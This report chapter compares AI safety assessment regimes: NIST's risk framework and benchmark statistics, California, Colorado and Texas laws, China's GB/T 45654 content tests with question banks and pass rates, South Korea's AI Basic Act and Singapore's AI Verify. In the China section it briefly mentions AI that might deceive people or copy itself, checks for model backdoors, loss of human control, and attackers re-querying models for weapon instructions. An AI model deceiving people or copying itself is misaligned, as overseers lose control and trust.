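The US federal government guides AI safety assessment mostly through voluntary documents that are free to read. Most come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and does not regulate companies. Its guidance binds a company only if a law, a contract or a government buyer refers to it. California, Colorado and Texas have passed laws that refer either to NIST's guidance or to standards in general, although Colorado has since repealed its law.

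### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

| Function | What the organisation does | At the labour department |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibilities | Names an official who can switch the chatbot off |
| Map | Describes the system's setting, the people affected and the risks | Notes that a claimant could lose benefits after a wrong answer about a deadline |
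| Measure | Analyses, tests and tracks the risks | Counts wrong answers about deadlines in English and Spanish |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, treats them and responds to incidents | Passes questions about appeals to a caseworker |

NIST lists 72 outcomes under these functions. One is that a system's remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST leaves the organisation to set.

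In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion for systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than 200 actions, according to Dhiman. The risks include confident false statements by a model and help with chemical or biological weapons. The labour department would have much more to do about false statements than about weapons, and it may choose its actions accordingly.

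The framework covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard, but differs from it in several ways.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four functions with 72 outcomes | Seven clauses of requirements and a list of 38 controls |
| Subject | An AI system in its setting | The organisation's management system |
| Wording | Voluntary outcomes and suggestions | Requirements that a company must meet to claim conformity |
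| Evidence | The organisation's own statement | A certificate from an independent body, if the company wants one |
| Test content | Outcomes that tests should demonstrate, with methods in separate guidance | A duty to get valid and comparable results, without methods |
| Acceptance thresholds | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |

A chatbot supplier can therefore tell the labour department that it is "aligned with NIST" without anyone having checked. If it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has at least looked at a sample of its records. But NIST has published far more detail on testing than the ISO standard contains. Dhiman suggests combining the two, using ISO/IEC 42001 as the management system and NIST's functions to handle risk.

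### The center that tests advanced models

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, evaluates advanced models and writes guidance for other evaluators. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has since given it its current name. NIST's *Super intelligence* page now uses "super intelligence" to refer to all of the agency's AI work.

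In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the Center's priorities as spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include setting a minimum level of safety. The Center has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to support evaluations when federal bodies buy AI. The Center also works with companies, including Scale AI, which used their partnership to publish a test of models' chemistry risks in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

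### What an evaluator should document

The Center's main guidance on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the draft covers those that software can grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have published a final version.

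Kristen Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the main recommendations. Applied to the benefits chatbot, they would produce a record like this:

| What to document | Example |
|---|---|
| How the organisation will use the result | To choose between two models |
| The ability under test | Answering claimants' questions about deadlines and eligibility |
| What the benchmark measures, and whether directly or as a proxy | 200 questions from real claimants are a direct measure, while a law exam is a proxy |
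| The procedure | The prompts, model settings, tools and grading rules |
| Internet access and protection against cheating | No web access, because the questions and answers are online |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error for each score |
| Limits of the claim | The result covers English questions about this year's rules |

Whether to allow internet access during a test is a difficult choice. A model with access may find the benchmark's answers online and score too high, but a test without access may underrate a chatbot that will look up the current rules on the department's website when people use it. Readers can allow for the error if they know which option the evaluator chose.

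The evaluator also has to record how much computation the model used. A model that reasons for longer often scores higher, so the department could choose a model based on scores from a setting it cannot afford to run for every claimant.

NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, built its July 2026 guidance on NIST's draft and added advice on choosing benchmarks. The guidance advises evaluators to inspect the test questions where possible and to check whether a benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high for it to tell them apart. It also advises them to check whether the benchmark has enough questions, and varied enough questions, to support the intended conclusion.

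### More answers are not more questions

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", which is its accuracy across all questions of the same kind. The department needs the second figure because claimants will also ask questions that are not among the 200 in the test.

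Suppose the evaluator puts each question to a model ten times. The model has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly on 150 of the questions but only a 35 percent chance on the other 50, so its average is 80 percent. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is

√(B/n + W/(nk)),

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs per question, B is the variance between questions (0.0675 here) and W is the average variance between runs of the same question (0.0925). This gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.8 percentage points. For accuracy on these 200 questions alone, the first term drops out and the margin is only 1.3 points.

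More runs reduce only the second term, so even with unlimited runs the margin would stay at 3.6 points. If the evaluator instead asked 2,000 different questions of the same kind once each, the number of answers would be the same but the margin would fall to 1.8 points.

NIST recommends a family of statistical models that separate the difficulty of questions from the randomness of answers. In tests on 22 advanced language models and three popular benchmarks, NIST found that these statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. Evaluators can also use them to find unusually hard questions, which are sometimes hard only because the answer key is wrong.

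### What benchmarks leave out

According to Kristen Smith, the Center considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less useful when judgements are subjective, conditions change or people work alongside the system. For example, a benchmark could measure whether the chatbot states a deadline correctly, but not whether a worried claimant understands the answer.

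Princeton researchers raised the issue of AI agents' reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An average score can hide differences in reliability. One chatbot might always answer the same 80 percent of questions correctly, while another has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly. If the first chatbot's errors all concern appeals, the department using it can send those questions to a caseworker. This wouldn't work for the second chatbot, because it could get any question wrong. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped to see the work expanded.

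NIST has since started three projects that go beyond public benchmarks. In July 2026 it announced one of them, AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data their developers have not seen, to avoid testing models on questions they were trained on. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

NIST AI 200-2 is a draft method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four stages, which lead from an organisation's objectives to a customised set of tests. The method would suit a state labour department, since public benchmarks are unlikely to cover that state's benefit rules.

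NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do compared with, say, an internet search. Uplift matters for dangerous abilities because a model may score well on chemistry questions without helping a novice in a laboratory. But measuring it precisely takes many participants. If 40 of 100 novices complete a task with a model and 25 of 100 do so with a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

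### Zero drafts

NIST guidance is not a technical standard in the formal sense, because no standards committee has agreed on it. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are proposed standards that it will give to a standards body as a starting point.

NIST first asks the public which topics to prioritise. For each topic it then publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. Finally, it submits the text to a standards body, whose committee can change it. Dunietz, who leads the project, gives two reasons for it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*: some AI standards are needed as soon as possible, and writing them takes expertise from a very wide range of people.

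The two goals conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST's solution is to consult them before the formal process starts, when they can send an email instead of joining a committee for years. For example, someone who advises benefit claimants could comment on a zero draft in an afternoon, but she would have no vote later, when a committee could remove her suggestions.

The pilot covers public documentation of models and datasets, and testing. The first zero draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began, and NIST took comments until 16 September. It lists the fields that a developer should or could fill in. The testing draft was still an outline that summer. It is meant to provide a general framework for planning tests and will not focus on specific methods.

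### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

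The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The legislature did not name a standard for developers to follow, and it let them define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Two frameworks from before the law took effect show how much such descriptions can vary. Anthropic listed many documents on security in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls, and promised to align with existing guidance "where appropriate". Google DeepMind relied mainly on security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, and recommended a level for each of several dangerous capabilities.

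Anthropic named more standards, but Google DeepMind's text is easier to check because a reader can look up the recommended security level and see which attackers it is meant to stop. Both companies used outside documents mainly for protecting models against theft. They wrote their own capability thresholds, for which no recognised standard exists.

SB 53 has more force than a pure disclosure rule because it requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law also forbids materially false statements about compliance. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

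This also gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one company promises to report a confidence interval for every test of dangerous capabilities, and a rival promises to "consider relevant NIST guidance". If both omit the intervals from a report, the law would penalise only the first company for breaking its promise, even though it had the better policy.

Outsiders can assess a developer's disclosures more easily when they have something to compare them with. If a developer says that it follows NIST AI 800-2, a researcher can check whether its reports give the purpose of each test, the settings and the uncertainty. There is little to check when the developer cites only "industry best practice". SB 53 can thus make NIST's guidance more influential without making it compulsory.

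Outsiders also need to be able to read the standard. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. Without the text, the public could not judge what a developer's claim to follow the framework meant.

### Defences in Colorado and Texas

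Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation itself and otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework. The Act named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the original defence.

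The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. Its prohibitions include developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework.

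Suppose a company that sells software for scoring prospective tenants finds in an internal review that an employee deliberately added postcodes to the model to keep out an ethnic group. The company removes them and claims the defence. It would then have to show that it substantially complied with a framework. The Generative AI Profile is a poor fit because the software generates scores, not text or images. The company could point to ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but the Texas legislature, unlike Colorado's, did not name that standard, so a court might have to decide whether it counts.

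Even a company that makes chatbots could find it hard to prove substantial compliance, because NIST wrote the profile so that organisations could select what suits them and set no pass mark. If the company carried out 150 of 200 suggested actions but skipped every test for harmful bias, a court could reasonably decide that it had not done enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would at least give the court an independent auditor's opinion, though not about the tenant software itself.

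For the defence, both legislatures required a company to find the problem as well as follow a framework, which gives companies a reason to look for problems. That incentive is weaker in Texas, where an unequal outcome is not enough by itself to prove intent. A company whose software disadvantages a group by accident may not have violated the act, and so may not need the defence.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

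State laws like these face federal opposition. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law for criticism.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override the statute, a court can strike it down, or the state can repeal it, as Colorado did. Losing SB 53 would end the duty to describe standards, and losing the Texas act would end the defence. NIST's framework would remain because it does not depend on either law. Dhiman notes that it also survived the January 2025 withdrawal of the executive order that had promoted it.

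### Speed and expertise without a minimum

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is how quickly NIST's work on benchmarks spread. The network of institutes used the January 2026 draft in its guidance six months later, while the European quality management standard took more than three years. NIST can publish a method before it is mature, because nobody gains a presumption of conformity by following it, and NIST can correct mistakes in the next draft. The Center's staff also test advanced models themselves, which few members of a standards committee can do.

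The comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, since guidance for evaluators needs less agreement than a text with legal effect. When NIST began preparing formal standards, it took 16 months to produce the first full zero draft, and the committee stage had not yet begun.

The objection to this guidance is that a developer can ignore all of it, or follow it and release a dangerous model anyway. The labour department can set a limit in its contract, but people who might be harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon have no contract with the developer. No one has to check the developer's results either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would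 reduce the pressure on them to please their clients.

Voluntary guidance also depends on the institution behind it. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said that the Center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the Center's independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the Center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST released the draft on uplift about two weeks later, so the Center was still producing guidance. But guidance only helps other evaluators test models. If the Center does not publish its own findings, the public will not learn how the models it tested performed.

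## National standards and mandatory assessments in China

China requires many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. The assessment method comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. This standard sets sample sizes and pass rates, whereas prEN 18228 lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable. The Chinese standard mainly covers the content of a service's answers, including answers about politics, and includes little about dangerous capabilities. The Chinese word *anquan* in its title can mean "safety" or "security", so translations differ.

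### Which services have to file

The assessment duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The draft measures would have required an assessment before any generative AI service was offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Rules from 2022 already used the narrower criterion to decide which recommendation algorithms needed an assessment and filing, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026).

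Suppose a travel company wants to offer the public a chatbot that plans trips and answers questions about China. If it has trained its own model and the service meets the criterion, it must file with the CAC. If the chatbot directly calls a model that another company has already filed, the travel company registers with the local internet regulator instead. Either way, it must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

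By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### A recommended standard in a compulsory procedure

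The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists GB/T 45654 as one. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is a mandatory standard, so its number, GB 45438, has no "T".

The recommended standard still matters in practice because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The travel company could use another method, but it would have to convince the regulator whose acceptance it needs. The standard offers no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity.

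Its predecessor, TC260-003, was more explicit about filing. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it as a technical document in February 2024. Providers were to assess themselves against it, or hire an outside assessor, and submit a report when they filed, according to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative had to sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and its legal part. A provider that missed a requirement could explain how another measure achieved the same effect.

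The 2025 standard omits these rules on reports and signatures and moves most of the numbers to an appendix that is only informative. The main text keeps only two numerical limits on content as requirements: at most 5 percent of the material in a data source may be illegal or harmful, and at least 90 percent of outputs must be acceptable. In TC260-003, all the pass rates were requirements, while the question bank sizes were recommendations.

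CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the new standard are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### Thirty-one risks and four collections

The English translation of the text in force, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
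| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, invasion of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Before testing, the provider builds a keyword library and three banks of questions. The minimum sizes are the same as in TC260-003.

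| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each risk in the first group, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions for testing outputs | 2,000 | 50 for each risk in the first two groups, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each risk in the first two groups | Monthly |
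| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics, including China's political system, history, culture, gender and health | Monthly |

The question banks must now cover every language and every type of content that the service generates, such as text or images. The provider also builds classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to recognise all 31 risks.

The minimum coverage for the output test adds up to 1,130 questions, so the travel company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It might add questions about dangerous hiking routes, or more questions that its model handles well.

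### Testing the data and the answers

The provider first takes a random sample from each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, and must not collect from that source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. The provider checks again after collection and filters all the data before training. The standard sets sample sizes for the later tests but not for these checks.

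| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type of data | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10 percent of each type of data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| People check the model's outputs | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Software checks the model's outputs | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
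| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The pass rate for software checks on training data is higher than for manual checks, presumably because people notice problems that software misses. A keyword search might flag a history of terrorism but miss terrorist propaganda that avoids the keywords.

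TC260-003 had the same pass rates as the 2025 standard, but two of its samples differed. It required a human check of 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, so a provider that trained on text and images had to check 4,000 items instead of the 8,000 required by the 2025 standard. For outputs, it required separate keyword and classifier tests of 1,000 questions each, which the 2025 standard merges into one test.

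A chatbot that refused every question would produce no harmful content and get a perfect score on the first refusal test, but it would fail the second. The travel company therefore cannot avoid political trouble by blocking every question about Chinese history. Its chatbot has to answer most of them, and the output test penalises answers that, for example, harm the national image.

The appendix also has minimum samples for checking records and consent.

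| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample |
|---|---|
| Records of the checks on data sources, before and after collection | 10 percent of each |
| Licences for open datasets | 10 percent of the datasets |
| Contracts and guarantees for purchased data | 10 percent of the transactions |
| Collection records for data the provider gathered itself | 1,000 items, with 100 of them checked for data whose owners forbade collection |
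| Users' permission to train on what they typed | 10 percent or 1,000 items |
| Consent or another legal basis for data known to contain personal information | 1,000 items or 10 percent |
| The same for data known to contain sensitive personal information | 1,000 items or 10 percent |
| Undetected personal information in the training data as a whole | 4,000 items |
| Undetected sensitive personal information in the training data as a whole | 4,000 items |
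| Separation of the people who label data from those who review the labels | 10 sets of documents |

A provider fails the personal information part of the assessment if even one sampled item contains personal information without consent or another legal basis, although up to 4 percent of the items in the human check of training data may be harmful.

Providers must reassess a model after an important update, check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and meet separate rules for models that run on a user's device. TC260-003 did not include the backdoor or on-device requirements, but it was stricter in other ways. For example, it required providers that built on another company's model to use one that had been filed, and to assess the security of their chip supply. It also required providers to act against users who entered illegal or harmful material three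 times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, providers set that limit themselves.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

In its introduction to TC260-003, CSET notes that some of the risks, such as bias and disclosure of personal data, are widely recognised internationally, while the rules on China's political system and history are specific to its tightly censored internet. A draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, also treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to CSET's translators.

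The standard has no category for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. An assessor could count instructions for making a nerve agent as content that the law prohibits or as a danger to health, but a provider can meet the minimum for both categories without any questions about weapons. TC260-003 instructed providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 text omits the passage.

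TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document on AI risks and countermeasures. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Its proposed countermeasures include keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It also discusses loss of human control over advanced systems.

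Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's use, intelligence and scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 is preparing a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Such a standard could set stricter requirements for a model that can design pathogens than for a travel chatbot, whereas GB/T 45654 applies the same pass rates to both.

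Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 14 September 2026, with updated risk categories and countermeasures (National Business Daily, *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》*, 2026). According to the same newspaper, the industry ministry consulted in March on plans for 121 industry standards, including one on the security of the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. That standard could cover some risks from AI agents, but neither the framework nor the planned standards change the tests in GB/T 45654.

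### International standards and Chinese ones

China takes part in SC 42 through its national standards body, the Standardization Administration of China, and hosted the subcommittee's first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018. It has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, as GB/T 45081-2024, so a Chinese company can use the same management system at home and abroad.

China writes its own standards for the content of generative AI. GB/T 45654 refers only to Chinese documents, including companion standards on training data and data labelling. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) is a Chinese standard for measuring how well large models understand and generate content. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help the travel company organise its assessment, but the company would still have to build the question banks.

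This division makes sense from China's point of view. Countries can agree that companies should assign responsibility for AI risks, but an international committee would be unlikely to accept harm to China's national image as a safety risk.

China's governance framework is meant to be easier for other countries to use. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, described version 1.0 as a neutral toolbox that other countries could adapt. An expert quoted by China Daily said version 2.0 aligned the framework further with international norms, such as trustworthy AI.

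### For and against fixed pass rates

Fixed numbers are easy to verify. If the travel company reports 870 acceptable answers out of 1,000, it has failed, and nobody needs to discuss what "appropriate" means. The test also requires little work. For a service that handles only text in one language, people check 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 outputs and 600 answers to the refusal questions. At one minute each, this takes about 93 hours, or less than two and a half weeks of work for one person. The small workload matters to a regulator that completed 133 filings in September and October 2026 alone.

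The required pass rate of 90 percent is also stricter than it looks. The questions target known risks, so ordinary conversations should produce far fewer bad answers. The requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes harmful content.

But companies can train for the test. Suppose the travel company writes 2,000 questions and trains its model on them until 97 percent of the answers are acceptable. The company passes, even though the rate is only 80 percent on questions the model has not seen, and customers will ask new questions. The standard does not forbid this, and even suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then retesting it. Monthly updates to the questions help only if the new ones are really different, and the company writes those too. The regulator or an outside assessor could solve the problem by testing with secret questions.

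Another weakness is that the overall rate weights every question equally. A bank of 2,000 questions can meet the minimum coverage with only 140 on other people's rights, a group of risks that includes harm to health. A model that answered all 140 badly and everything else well would score about 93 percent and pass. A model that failed every question in the "socialist core values" group would fail overall, because that group has at least 400 questions. A separate pass rate for each risk would stop a model from passing despite failing a whole group, but 20 questions are too few to measure the rate for one risk reliably.

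The numerical requirements may also suit the companies that have to meet them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) lists 41 organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. JTC 21 discloses less about who employs its experts.

A pass, even if obtained honestly, is weak evidence that a system is safe for a specialised use. GB/T 45654 requires only 40 questions on inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, and these could all be about finance. In *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Qi and Fang call for assessments that adapt to the setting, and they try out their framework on AI that assists doctors.

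To assess dangerous capabilities, a regulator would need to know whether a model can give usable instructions for a weapon such as a nerve agent at all, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. A pass rate of 90 percent would be the wrong kind of limit, because an attacker can keep asking until the model gives the instructions.

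## How South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom use international standards

South Korea requires AI safety assessment by law and explains the method in its own government guidelines, while officials watch how international standards develop. Singapore has matched its voluntary testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The United Kingdom's national standards body has published a European standard written for a law that does not apply in the UK.

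### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes three regulatory tracks:

| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative or high-impact | Notify users in advance and label the product |
| High-performance | Have a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report on these measures |
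| High-impact | Have a plan to protect users, let people supervise the system and intervene, document safety measures, and try to assess the effect on fundamental rights |

A company can have more than one set of duties. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a company that develops generative AI and uses it to screen loans has the duties of both a generative AI provider and a high-impact AI provider. If its model is large enough, the safety rules for high-performance AI apply too, because a system can be subject to both these and the high-impact rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. People who only receive the service, such as loan applicants, have no duties.

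South Korea classes AI as high-performance if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The draft rules also cover systems that the authorities designate for other reasons, according to Baker Botts, another law firm. California also uses 10^26, while the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. Developers often estimate training computation as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it exceeds the EU's threshold but not South Korea's. It would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

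Baker Botts describes four layers of rules. The Act creates the duties, and an enforcement decree implements them. Notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT then specify what to document, when to file it, and how to manage risks and incidents. The lowest layer consists of guidelines with methods, checklists, examples and forms. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the ministry intends them to shape how companies comply. They serve many of the same purposes as harmonised standards in the EU, but the ministry issues them itself, without a vote by national standards bodies.

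### What a Korean impact assessment contains

Providers of high-impact AI must make efforts to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they build it into a product or service. The legal publisher Chambers lists three elements of this assessment in the draft decree. In December 2025 the government said that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The loan-screening company might fill in the elements like this:

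| Element in the draft decree | Example |
|---|---|
| The people whose rights the product may affect, including groups with certain characteristics | Self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, and foreign residents with short credit histories |
| The types of fundamental rights | Equality and privacy |
| The content and scope of the social and economic effects | A rejected applicant may lose a flat, because many Korean tenants borrow to pay a large deposit |

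None of these elements limits how often the software may wrongly reject people or how much rejection rates may differ between groups. The duty also only requires a company to make an effort, so one that did a superficial assessment could argue that it had tried. A provider under the EU's Article 9, by contrast, must have a working risk management system.

It is unclear whether a company can prove compliance with the Act by following an ISO/IEC standard or holding a national certificate. The loan-screening company therefore should not treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a substitute for the steps in the decree and notices. It could still reuse some of the work done for the certificate, because clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess the effects on individuals, groups and societies, which overlaps with the first and third elements. But the company could write that assessment without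 naming any fundamental right, in which case it would have to add the second element.

### The grace period

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the Act's first year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo reports, so a company that ignores them is still breaking the law.

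South Korea's fines are small. Chambers puts the maximum at 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) for breaches such as failing to give users advance notice, while California can seek up to US$1 million per violation from the largest developers. The ministry can also order a company to suspend or correct a service, and a large company would probably fear a suspension more than the fine.

Officials have said they may extend the grace period, depending on market conditions and how international standards evolve, according to the Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. They have good reason to wait, because if the ministry started fining companies under its own methods in 2027 and SC 42 published a different method a year later, exporters would have to run both or hope that the ministry changed its guidelines. But the EU's experience suggests that the wait for a standards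 committee could last years, and rejected loan applicants would have weaker protection in the meantime.

### Singapore's voluntary tests

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Companies use it voluntarily to show customers and others how they manage their AI. Its process checks are grouped under headings such as fairness, robustness, accountability and human oversight, and a company can work through them with an online tool.

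IMDA has also published a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on large language models. Testing an application differs from testing the model inside it. Suppose the loan company adds a chatbot, built on another company's model, that explains interest rates. Even if the model did well in every general test, the chatbot could quote the wrong rate because someone had uploaded last year's price list. The company would find this error only by testing the finished chatbot with its instructions, documents and filters in place.

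Singapore both adopts standards from SC 42 and contributes to them. The government agency Enterprise Singapore leads the national adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and an accreditation programme for it, according to TechNode Global. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of SC 42's series on testing AI, builds on Singapore's AI Verify and starter kit and is meant to make test results more reproducible and easier to compare. If the international method stays close to Singapore's, companies that already use the starter kit will have less to change when foreign customers ask for the international one. Singapore has only six million people, so other countries would be unlikely to follow a standard it wrote alone.

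### Following one requirement through its crosswalks

Singapore links AI Verify to other frameworks through crosswalks. Making a crosswalk involves fixing the edition of each text, splitting both into separate requirements, and listing, for each requirement in one text, the parts of the other that deal with the same thing. IMDA and NIST jointly made a crosswalk between AI Verify and the NIST framework, and published the table in October 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other.

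Suppose the loan company already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under section A.4 of that standard's list of controls, it has documented the data, tools, computers and people its software needs. It now wants to know how much these records will help it with the other two frameworks.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps all of section A.4 to a single AI Verify check, 12.1, under "Organisational Considerations". The company can therefore start on check 12.1 with the records it has.

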